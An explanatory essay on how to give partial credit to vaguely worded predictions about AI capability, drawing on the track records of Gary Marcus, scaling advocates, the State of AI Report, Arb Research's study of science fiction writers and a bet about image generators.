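# Assigning partial credit to loosely worded predictions about AI capability

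## What makes a prediction about AI hard to mark

Many famous predictions about artificial intelligence are loosely worded, with no date, no threshold and no probability. When someone later checks whether such a prediction came true, the best answer is often "partly". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of current AI systems, faced this problem in January 2025 when he reviewed his forecasts for 2024. He had predicted that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. He judged this overstated but true "for some folks but not all", so he thought it perhaps deserved "partial credit".

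Marcus did not say how much credit the forecast deserved, and a reader can't work it out because the forecast doesn't specify how many people had to lose faith or how to count them. He pointed to a Wall Street Journal headline about early customers who doubted that Microsoft's AI assistant was worth the money, and he conceded that many people were still enthusiastic. A marker (the person, panel or language model that grades a prediction) could reasonably give the forecast half a point, a quarter or nothing. This forecast was about public mood, but claims about what AI systems can and cannot do raise the same difficulty. People on both sides of the argument cite their record on such claims as a reason to believe their next ones.

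### The systems and the two camps

Most of the disputed claims concern large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a collection of simple numerical units whose connections a computer adjusts during training. Its basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. Successive generations of OpenAI's GPT series, which made the approach famous, used more computing power and more text. They could do things their predecessors could not, but still made mistakes that few people would make. Any ability these models have in grammar or arithmetic came from training, not from rules that people wrote into them, so two informed people could look at the same model in 2020 and expect opposite things of a larger one.

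Symbolic critics hold that neural networks need explicit symbol manipulation, the kind of operations on rules and variables used in algebra and ordinary computer programs, to reason reliably. Marcus traces his list of weak spots in factuality, reasoning and compositionality (building the meaning of a whole from its parts) back to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. The critics expected larger models to keep failing in these areas. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus wrote in December 2025 that he had repeatedly warned that such systems "would never be reliable enough" and that more data would not cure their hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) again counted unreliability among the warnings that had proved correct, though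 he allowed that there is "an argument that things are improving".

Scaling boosters expect current methods to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, through more computing power, data and training, usually soon. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* opens with an early version of this view, a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that GPT-2 would do "amazing things" given the compute and the data. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Scaling Hypothesis* that much larger models were affordable and that models of this type would give other AI systems an understanding of language, people and the world. The most quoted statement came in May 2022 from Nando de Freitas of Google's DeepMind, which had just released Gato, a single system that could control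 a robot arm and write poetry. He wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints the full thread. Some boosters gave dates. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027.

### The six parts of a prediction

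In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) said that high-status pundits protect themselves by making bold claims that seem risky but aren't. They describe something vivid but leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. The forecasting tournaments Tetlock studies require explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods.

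It helps to separate a claim about AI into six parts. The subject is the system, or class of systems, that the claim covers. The ability is what that system will or will not do, and the threshold is how well and how often it must do it. The date is when the claim falls due. The confidence is the probability the predictor assigns to the claim, and the mechanism is the reason for expecting the outcome.

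The table applies these parts to three loosely worded predictions and, for comparison, a careful one. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made the careful prediction, giving AI systems about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It came true in July, when several AI systems got perfect marks. Cotra scored the prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

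| Part | "will never truly understand" | "will remain unreliable" | "scale is all you need" | Cotra's Olympiad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Unclear: language models, or any machine? | Unclear: today's models, or their successors too? | Current methods, made larger | AI systems |
| Ability | "Understand", undefined | Correct work, on tasks nobody names | General intelligence, implied | Solving a mathematics problem |
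| Threshold | "Truly", with no measure | No error rate | None | The hardest problem of the 2026 contest |
| Date | All future dates | No end date | None | End of 2026 |
| Confidence | No number, sounds certain | No number, sounds certain | No number, sounds certain | About 80% |
| Mechanism | None in the phrase | None in the phrase | Scale is sufficient | None |

The claim that AI "will never truly understand" is hard to mark because "truly" is undefined. A model may summarise a contract and answer hard questions about it, and a critic can still reply that this is not true understanding, without saying what would be. The lack of a date is not much of a problem, since "never" covers every date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts impossibility claims as predictions for this reason. For example, the conservation of energy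 implies that every perpetual motion machine will fail, whenever somebody builds it.

A prediction that AI "will remain unreliable" is hard to mark without an error rate. It could hardly fail if "unreliable" means "sometimes wrong", since all these systems make errors, as people do, but it is risky if the word means "worse than a competent professional at the same job". The version in Marcus's list for 2025 had a date but no error rate.

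The boosters' slogan differs from the other predictions because it offers a mechanism and barely specifies an outcome. It is also largely a label for other people's views, and its sharpest definition comes from an opponent. In *What game over for the latest paradigm*, Marcus described the hypothesis in 2022 as AGI arising from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation". De Freitas's thread was looser. Besides bigger models, it called for smarter memory, better efficiency and "innovative data", and Marcus admitted at the time that his nickname for the position, "Scaling-Uber-Alles", was "not entirely fair". The difference could decide the mark. Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since bet that somebody will find a new architecture as big an advance as the transformer, the network design behind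 current language models. If AGI came from very large models built on such a design, the slogan would be false on Marcus's definition and arguably true on de Freitas's.

Some of the missing parts turn up elsewhere in a predictor's writing. The phrase "will remain unreliable" gives no mechanism, but Marcus's 2022 essay offered three ways scaling could fail: data might run short, computing power might run short, or some important tasks might not improve with size. His example of the last was a test of implied meaning, such as recognizing that "I wore gloves" means "no" in reply to a question about leaving fingerprints. The best model scored 80.6%. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a critical essay on Astral Codex Ten, reconstructed a further argument, that the models' absurd mistakes show they lack a model of the world and that they will stay deficient until someone adds one. Grading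 only the slogan would be unfair to the predictor and would leave out the most testable material.

### Why true-or-false marking fails in both directions

Marking loosely worded predictions as simply true or false lets weak claims count as hits. In the same January 2025 review, Marcus called his seven core predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money". One was that there would be no massive advance, and he could fairly point out that OpenAI had released nothing it considered worthy of the name GPT-5. But 2024 was also the year of OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus gave o3 "a possible asterisk", since OpenAI had announced it in December without releasing it. Someone who regards reasoning models as the largest advance in years would mark the prediction false. Both graders could defend their marks from the wording, but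 a mark of true or false doesn't show that they disagree.

Predictions without deadlines are also hard to mark fairly. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a post about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, noted that "never" is testable while "ever" is not. One counterexample refutes "machines will never do this", but no amount of waiting confirms it, whereas one success confirms "machines will do this some day" and no delay refutes it. Anyone who marks only the settled claims will therefore record only wrong predictions from critics who said "never" and only correct ones from boosters who said "some day", whatever the merits of either side.

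Strict marking also discards information. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his day, arguing among other things that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. Large language models now routinely handle ambiguous sentences, so a strict marker would mark his claim false. Yet Armstrong and colleagues found his paper strikingly prescient about the decades after it, and far more accurate than the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, whose expert organisers hoped for a significant advance on language, abstraction or similar problems in one summer. Marking Dreyfus's claim false gives it the same score as an idle guess and leaves out that he had seen where the difficulty lay.

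Careful wording makes predictions easier to mark but does not remove all ambiguity. Cotra gave a roughly 20% chance that during 2026 AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed the results, but several people objected that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. Planned Obsolescence records the outcome as ambiguous under the literal wording but "beaten in spirit", which a mark of "true" or "false" would not convey.

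Partial credit can reasonably be criticised for inviting generosity, because a predictor who missed can nearly always find something that went the right way. The annual *State of AI Report*, whose team has published and graded its own forecasts since 2018, defends its strictness about deadlines with the line "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is a good reason to write down what earns a fraction of a point before awarding any, but not to mark every forecast simply right or wrong, and the same team has awarded partial credit since its first batch of forecasts.

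### What the choice of rule does to a real record

The State of AI Report grades each forecast a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial is a forecast that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold that was approached but not crossed. Of the 69 forecasts graded through the 2026 edition, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The score is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial earns half a point.

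Those are the two overall scores the team publishes. The table adds scores under two other rules a marker might choose, and also gives all four scores for the two most recent batches of ten.

| Treatment of partials | All 69 forecasts | Made in 2024 | Made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| Half credit | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Full credit | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| Left out of the count | 59% | 63% | 40% |

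The 2024 batch had five hits, two partials and three misses, and the 2025 batch had two hits, five partials and three misses. Whether the forecasters got worse depends entirely on how much credit a partial earns. If partials earn none, their score fell by more than half, from five to two. If partials earn full credit, it stayed at seven.

A flat half point also covers very different situations. Loose wording led to partial credit for the 2018 forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion, which has the note "not entirely clear how to evaluate this" in the full scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. The forecast that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway the 2026 elections got partial credit because, as the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains, the backlash had arrived but its effect on the November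 results was still unresolved at publication. A forecast of at least five new quantum machine learning companies also got partial credit, when about four appeared. Of the three, half a point looks natural only for this near miss.

The verdicts also don't always follow the stated rule. Two forecasts from 2023 had not happened when the team graded them. One got a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", and the other got a miss with the comment "Not quite yet — let's give it another year". An older forecast was that small image-recognition networks would match a record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the record holder's 2.44 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The best candidate reached 89.53% with about a fifth of those parameters, which is a partial by the published definition, but the scorecard lists it as a hit. Changing it would move the overall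 score by only a point or so. Outsiders can spot the discrepancy only because the team prints its reasons, and the team also advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". One of these forecasters' open forecasts for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027", even though they set out to write checkable claims.

### The order of the work

When a claim is loosely worded, the marker has to make it precise afterwards, and doing this in a set order guards against choosing a rule to suit the result. The marker first gathers the claims in their original wording, including those that nobody quotes any more, and splits compound claims into units that can be right or wrong separately. The marker then lists the readings of each claim, which are the definite things its author could reasonably have meant at the time, and writes resolution criteria specifying what evidence would settle each reading.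 Averaging the results over the readings gives the truth credit, a number from 0 to 1. "Will never truly understand" and "will remain unreliable" both need lengthy treatment because their key words have several defensible meanings.

The marker next considers the claim's difficulty and the predictor's confidence, because a claim that almost everyone would have made should get less credit than one that few would have made. The marker then judges the mechanism separately from the date, so that a predictor with the right reason but the wrong year does not get the same mark as one who got both wrong. Other markers grade the predictions independently to find out how much the scores depend on the marker. These steps must come before it is safe to score symbolic critics and scaling boosters by the same rules, compare them, and ask how far to trust the comparison.

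## Collecting the claims and splitting them into units

People tend to remember the predictions that turned out strikingly right or strikingly wrong. A record built from memory, or from the quotations that a predictor's admirers and opponents pass around, leaves out the unremarkable predictions in between. To avoid this, before reading anything, the marker fixes the sources and the period, such as every newsletter post between two dates, and then collects every claim about the future in them.

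davegoldblatt, in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, followed a rule like this for Marcus, taking every testable claim from the 474 posts he had published on Substack since May 2022. That came to 2,218 claims. Someone without time to check thousands of claims can draw posts at random and take every claim from each one, which keeps the claims in context and leaves no room for favourites. The price is some sampling error. When about half the claims are hits, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of independent claims. A sample of 100 therefore fixes the hit rate to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5.

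It is hard to know when to stop reading a repetitive author. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu had this problem with Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of AI, while writing *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). For an earlier review of futurists, Luu had read whole books and generally stopped once an author kept making the same point, but by that rule he would have stopped reading Zitron almost at once. He instead asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without favouring right or wrong ones, and looked at the posts behind them. This was better than picking predictions by hand, but it doesn't show what share of Zitron's predictions the list caught, as a random sample of his posts would.

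For each claim, the marker keeps the exact words, the date and the surrounding paragraphs. The marker also logs every excluded claim and the reason for excluding it, because exclusions can change a score as much as marks can. For example, dropping ten misses from a record of 50 hits in 100 claims raises the score from 50% to 56%, and readers can't detect the change if they see only the remaining claims.

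### Telling forecasts from descriptions and slogans

A statement is a forecast if events after its publication could make it true or false. In December 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI's products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". Luu thought this was plainly false but left it out of the predictions because it was about the past year. Statements like this belong in a separate tally of factual accuracy. Otherwise, critics and boosters could earn prediction credit for describing errors a model was already making or things it could already do.

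Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a sentence is a prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in the present tense in a book published in 1999. "Language models can't reason" might describe the models available at the time, or it might mean that no model of this kind will ever reason. The surrounding sentences often show which is meant. If they don't, the marker should keep both readings.

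Insults and slogans go in the log but are scored only if the surrounding text supplies a claim. De Freitas's "The Game is Over!" can't be scored alone, but the rest of the thread lists what larger models would need, which gives a marker claims to assess.

### "Though", "because", "and" and "or"

Many sentences contain more than one prediction, and the word that joins them affects how to split them. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Intelligent roads did not arrive, and local roads stayed conventional. If each half counts equally, Kurzweil gets half a point, even though the half that came true required no change.

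"A, though B" should become two units, because either half can be true without the other. The "though" also limits the main claim, and someone who expected intelligent roads everywhere would have been more wrong than Kurzweil. Giving the easy half less weight for difficulty keeps it from earning too much credit, while deleting it would hide a limit that the author stated.

When a prediction takes the form "A, because B", it is better to enter the outcome in the main tally and the reason in a separate column for mechanism claims. If Kurzweil had written that local roads would stay conventional because intelligent highways would absorb all the money, he would have been right about the outcome and wrong about the reason, and half a point would not show which was which. Luu reports a real case from 2024, when Zitron argued that hallucinations were as rare as they were going to get and that AI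 performance had therefore reached its ceiling. Luu judged both the forecast and the reason wrong. Scoring them as two ordinary units would count one mistake twice, and would have given Zitron double credit if he had been right.

The choice of rule matters a lot for lists joined by "and". Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would be using personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and that by 2019 neural nets and genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by mutation and selection) would be in wide use. Luu marked both predictions false because of the "and", noting that only the book-sized computers in the first list had come true. Neural nets were certainly in wide use by 2019, but for the table, we assume that genetic algorithms were not.

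| Kurzweil's claim | Parts | Parts that came true | Credit if the parts share one point | Credit if every part must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent highways, though conventional local roads | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neural nets and genetic algorithms in wide use | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 3 (38%) | 1.25 out of 3 (42%) | 0 out of 3 (0%) |

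Counting all eight parts equally gives the sentence about small computers half the total weight, just because it contains a long list. Letting the parts share one point avoids this and is the better default. The every-part rule suits claims that require several things together, such as a forecast that a single system will both write poetry and control a robot arm. Two systems that each did one of these things would not fulfil it.

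Splitting a prediction joined by "or" can produce a false failure, because the prediction is correct if either part comes true. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the post and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu still left the claim out because it was close to a tautology, as a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. This example concerns a company's finances rather than AI capability, but the same mistake is easy to make with "models will either get much bigger or stop improving".

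The marker should write these splitting rules down before starting, because the same text can be split into very different numbers of units. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract the predictions from a single newspaper article, and the count varied from 6 to 17 between runs.

### Ten restatements of one idea

Someone who writes every week will repeat favourite claims. Suppose a critic says in ten posts that language models will keep making things up, which proves true, and also makes five unrelated predictions, which all fail. The critic scores 10 out of 15 (67%) if every statement counts separately, but 1 out of 6 (17%) if the repeated claim counts only once.

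Repetition also makes a record look more certain than it is. Survey statisticians correct for this using an effective sample size, n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of claims, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how correlated the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a hundred claims are really ten claims stated ten times each, the effective size is 10, and the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to more than 30. With the same group sizes but a ρ of 0.5, the effective size is about 18.

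Two statements can be grouped and share one point if the same evidence would settle both in the same way. The marker still records the date of each statement, because the earliest was probably the hardest to make. A new deadline makes a new claim, however, so someone who announces every January that AGI will arrive that year, or that progress will stop that year, makes a separate prediction each time.

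The two ways of counting give very different totals for the Marcus dataset. One analysis scored 2,218 claims separately, while a second, by a different language model, used 164 themes, which would be 13 or 14 claims per theme if both covered the same ground. In a discussion reproduced on frontpage, a copy of the Hacker News forum, one commenter objected that the dataset seemed to evaluate each claim independently, and suggested devaluing true claims that support a false one. Devaluing them goes too far, since a correct observation is still correct when its author draws a bad conclusion from it. But the worry is reasonable, and reporting the large conclusions separately would keep many small correct details from outweighing them.

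### How Arb Research scored three science fiction writers

Arb Research, a small consultancy, has made the fullest attempt to do all this with old, loosely worded predictions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the project and its results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He wanted to know whether people who think carefully about distant technology are hopeless at predicting it. The economist Tyler Cowen had warned against answering this by selecting people famous for having been right.

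Karnofsky therefore chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who were famous for their stories. He remembered the phrase, looked up the names, and did not try other authors first. Arb then scored only their non-fiction. One reader still suspected some selection bias, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous might never have been counted among the Big Three.

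Arb gathered every book, essay and interview it could get in digital form, 475 files covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction. This was a convenience sample, and the works available digitally may not be typical of the rest. Staff searched the files for word patterns that suggest a prediction, read through them by hand, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. Spicer says the whole project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the data.

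Contractors helped score the resulting hundreds of predictions. A prediction got 2 if it was "unambiguously right", 1 if it was "ambiguous or near miss" and 0 if it was "unambiguously wrong". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5: 1 was already generally known, 2 was the expert consensus, 3 was speculative but on trend, 4 was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 was prescient, with no trend to go on. Karnofsky did not ask for ratings of the writers' confidence.

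The table gives Karnofsky's figures for predictions made at least 30 years ahead whose target dates have passed, along with a stricter score calculated from the same counts. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Score with the middle grade left out | 44% | 47% | 32% |
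| Score with the middle grade counted as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Difficult predictions only, middle grade left out | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's predictions were quite impressive, Clarke's solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein's bad. A pooled score would mostly reflect Clarke's predictions, because he made 325 of the 458, many of them about the details of rocketry.

Heinlein's entries show why a marker should take every claim, since either of his two predictions about the common cold would have misled on its own. Karnofsky admired Heinlein's forecast that people would probably still be looking for a cure, until he found another source in which Heinlein predicted that the common cold would be conquered, along with cancer and tooth decay.

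Asimov's best-known correct prediction shows why splitting matters. In 1964 he wrote that people would see as well as hear the person they telephoned, and could use the screen to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky thought the part about documents would have been impressive even in 2004. But Gizmodo pointed out that a sceptic could call the prediction a common futurist trope of the 1950s and 60s, when Bell Labs was already working on videophones. Splitting the prediction into two units allows a low difficulty rating for the videophone and a high one for the reading screen.

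### Corrections, and the argument over Heinlein's "C.O.D."

Arb published its spreadsheets, offered $5 for every cell that a reader got it to change, and promised to list all criticisms, accepted or not. One reader asked about a prediction, attributed to Asimov in 1990, that permanent space cities would exist within ten years. Arb had assumed the ten-year deadline because most of the book was about the world up to 2000, but this passage looked ahead to the year 3000. Arb moved the claim to its list of unresolved predictions and offered the reader $10.

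Another reader objected to several of the marks given to Heinlein's predictions. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne command post. Arb's data collector agreed that this was a mistake and changed the mark to ambiguous, though the reader thought it should be a plain miss.

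Arb's marker and the reader never agreed about a line on interplanetary travel. Heinlein wrote that it was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D.", meaning cash on delivery, and "It's yours when you pay for it." The marker took this as a forecast of commercial travel between planets, which hasn't happened. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready if anyone, including a government, was willing to fund it, in which case Heinlein was arguably right. The data collector replied that people buy ordinary goods cash on delivery, so "you" had to be a consumer. The reader answered that nobody would add "when you pay for it" about something cheap.

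Then the reader found the original essay in a book he owned. The passage around the line was about lunar hospitals for the elderly, which favoured Arb's reading. But the book also had a comment Heinlein added in 1965, "and now we are paying for it and the cost is high", which suggests that he counted government spaceflight. The reader admitted that Heinlein could have written this to rescue the prediction, and that the comment might count against Heinlein, since no one had reached another planet despite the spending.

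The context changed how likely each of the two readings was, though it did not settle which was right. Copying only the sentence into a spreadsheet would have lost that evidence. A marker should therefore store the original surrounding text separately from the author's later explanations, and give those explanations less weight.

### Luu's objections

In September 2022, Luu published a long review of futurists. Linch, in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* (2022), wrote that the review argues, against Karnofsky and Arb, that the futurists' record is "overall quite bad". Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the best futurist with enough scorable claims scored about 10%.

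Luu objected to some of the entries Arb had included. One marked "unambiguously right" was a string of questions by Asimov about whether computers would make sport less interesting, which no outcome could have proved wrong. Others were only claims that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend would become somewhat more important. Luu also objected that Karnofsky had left out near misses, which Luu thought should count as misses. Of Asimov's predictions about purely technological capabilities, 11 were right, 4 wrong and 8 in the middle, so his score is 73% if the middle group is left out and 48% if it counts as misses. Luu's larger complaint was that such choices all raised the result, and that Karnofsky then used it to defend today's much more precise forecasts about AI.

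Arb's data collector had already conceded that most of the entries were very far from modern forecasting questions that resolve cleanly. Karnofsky had written that he did not always agree with the marks and could easily imagine other people reading the results differently. *dan luu on futurist predictions* focuses on the criticism of Karnofsky, but its author would evaluate track records "pretty differently" from Luu.

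Luu is right that the questions and the "may well" entries should never have become units. But his strict reading is less useful as a general rule for loosely worded predictions, because it would remove many of them before scoring. Luu saw value in scoring vague predictions and near misses, but called it a different exercise from his own. He also accepted that the three novelists would still score well above his futurists after stricter marking. Much of the remaining dispute comes from a flaw in Arb's scale, which gives the same grade to claims that nearly came true and claims that nobody could interpret. Separate codes for the two would have let readers easily apply Luu's rule to the published totals, which they can't do now.

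## Writing the test after the outcome is known

A marker who knows what happened can nearly always find a definition that gives the verdict they want. Suppose an enthusiast wrote in 2022 that by June 2025 image generators would have mastered drawing what people describe. "Mastered" can mean getting ordinary scenes right, as an admirer might read it, or getting every scene right, however strange, as an opponent might. Neither marker needs to be dishonest, because once people know the outcome, the definition that suits their view of the author tends to look like the obvious one.

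The safeguard is to settle the readings, and how much each one counts, before looking at the evidence.

### Readings, weights and a formula

The author's examples are the best guide to what the words meant, because people who make loose predictions are often describing something impressive or stupid they just saw a system do. If an author complained that a system put the hat on the man instead of the cat, a later system that puts the hat on the correct figure has done what the author doubted, even if it makes mistakes in scenes with ten objects. The test should use new examples of the same kind and difficulty, though, because developers may have trained newer systems on the published ones.

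The marker then writes three readings of the prediction. The strict reading is the hardest to fulfil, the lenient reading is the easiest, and the central reading lies between them. When a prediction says that AI will fail at something, the strict reading sets the lowest bar for AI success. For example, "AI will never draw hands properly" is hardest to fulfil if "properly" only means "recognisably", because even a modest success would refute it. For each reading, the marker lists which systems count, how many tries they get, who judges the results and what would make the reading false.

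Each reading of the claim gets a weight equal to the probability that the author meant it, and the weights add up to 1. Where possible, someone who hasn't seen the outcome evidence should set the weights, using only the claim, its date and the surrounding text. This person can know roughly how AI has developed, as almost everyone does, and still not know how image generators did on a particular test. If no such person is available, an admirer and a critic of the author can set weights separately and average them.

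The marker freezes the readings and weights by sending a dated copy to someone else. Only then does the marker look at the evidence and calculate the truth credit:

s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Here w is the weight of a reading, and r is 1 if the claim came true under that reading and 0 if it did not.

If the enthusiast had also promised that people would soon be able to type anything and get a picture of it, that would favour the strict reading, which would then get a weight of 0.5. In June 2025, ChatGPT's image generator drew five odd scenes correctly on the first try but still made mistakes in more complicated ones.

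| Reading | What "mastered" means | Weight | Result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Any scene a person can describe in a few sentences comes out right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Central | Short scenes with a few objects usually come out right at the first try | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Lenient | Such scenes come out right at least once in ten tries | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Truth credit (s) | | | | 0.5 |

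A score of 0.5 means the evidence leaves an even chance that what the author meant came true. Swapping the weights on the strict and lenient readings would raise the score to 0.8 on the same evidence, so the scorer has to set the weights before assessing the evidence.

The weights are guesses, and the formula may make them look like measurements. But marking a claim simply true or false also assigns weights, giving 1 to the marker's preferred reading and 0 to all the others. With the formula, the marker at least has to state the weights.

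### When a reading has no result

Some readings can't be scored. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, treats two such cases differently. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but it's unclear how the question applies to them.

An old claim about how well an AI model drew hands may be unscoreable for lack of evidence if the company withdrew the model years ago and nobody kept its outputs. If "mastered" is read to mean that the system has an inner understanding of the scene, that reading is unscoreable unless somebody can name an observation that would count against it. Near misses and readings that would merely be tedious to test can still be scored.

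When a reading is unscoreable, the marker drops it and divides the credit from the other readings by their total weight. If the lenient reading in the table had no result, the score would be 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. The marker should also publish the dropped weight and the range of scores it leaves possible, here 0.3 to 0.5. When more than half the weight is unscoreable, it seems best to mark the whole claim unscoreable. This cut-off is arbitrary, so it should also be recorded in the frozen copy.

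### The letter and the spirit of a criterion

A criterion can be clear and still measure the wrong thing. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim gives the example of pundits who predict "increased Chinese aggression this year" and grade themselves highly whatever happens. A prediction market would ask whether a confrontation between countries will cause a death in the South China Sea before the end of the year, which is much easier to settle but is a different question. In the original Good Judgment forecasting tournament, a question of this kind resolved when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer, an event that had little to do with Chinese military aggression.

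Manheim compares the problem to accounting. American accounting relies mainly on detailed rules, and clever accountants keep finding gaps in them. International accounting relies more on broad principles, such as consistency and good faith, and trusts accountants to apply them. Rules are more useful when the people making the decisions can't be trusted. This is a good argument for fixed criteria when marking in hindsight, because the marker knows the answer and may have a favourite. But Manheim notes that readers of a forecast care more about the question behind it than its exact wording.

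In a discussion below the essay, Manheim suggested that intent should decide the result when the wording is ambiguous, but not when it is clear. Another forecaster objected that people disagree about what is clear. His examples included a question that he and its author had found completely unambiguous but another predictor had not.

Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters can read them before deciding to take part. Someone who made a loosely worded prediction never agreed to the criteria a marker wrote years later, so if a criterion turns out to measure something other than the reading it was meant to test, the marker should correct it. Predictors are still bound by their own clear words, so someone who said "by 2025" can't claim in 2026 that they meant "fairly soon". The marker should publish the scores under both the original and corrected criteria,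 so that corrections don't become a way to change the verdict.

One proposal for live forecasts is to ask many nearly identical questions, each worded slightly differently, and to grade every one strictly as worded. Two versions will sometimes resolve in opposite ways, but a single loophole can no longer decide the whole result. The drawback is that forecasters would have to keep every version up to date. Marking in hindsight avoids most of that work because the predictor has no more forecasts to make.

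Suppose someone said in 1970 that future progress would be in computers and not in rockets. A marker could score this prediction with three tests, comparing the two industries' shares of the economy, the fall in the cost of a calculation with the fall in the cost of reaching orbit, and the number of computer owners with the number of people who have flown in a rocket. The choice of test hardly matters if all three give the same result, but if they don't, readers should know that the score depends on that choice.

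Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* is a small play-money market on nine of Marcus's predictions for 2029, including that "pure" language models will still hallucinate and make stupid errors. Its creator considers some of the marks Marcus gave his own 2024 predictions debatable and plans to resolve the market by "general consensus" of some sort. Because that standard is not well defined, the creator has promised not to bet.

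When another user offered stricter criteria, the creator doubted that they would get closer to the right answer. The creator also distrusted the alternatives, because predictors are lenient with themselves, traders in a poll would vote for their own positions, and it would be odd to let a language model decide whether language models make errors. These worries are reasonable, and little is at stake when people are playing for internet points. But traders have to guess what the creator will count as well as what the models will do. They gave hallucinations a 67% chance and stupid errors only 50%, although a single stupid error would be enough on a literal reading. Using a consensus formed in 2029 to score someone's track record would also bring back the original problem, because everyone taking part would know the outcome.

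### The bet between Scott Alexander and Vitor

Writing the test in advance removes much, but not all, of this difficulty, as a three-year bet about image generators showed. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was trying to design stained-glass windows with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. It could draw the things he asked for but often combined them wrongly. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. Alexander wrote that he expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research".

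A commenter called Vitor thought this naive. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reproduces the exchange. Vitor argued that the system lacked an internal model of the world and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI. Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas on making the disagreement testable. Alexander accepted, partly because he had seen larger language models fix errors Marcus had found in smaller ones.

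They agreed on five scenes, each in a set style:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library and, on her shoulder, a raven with a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

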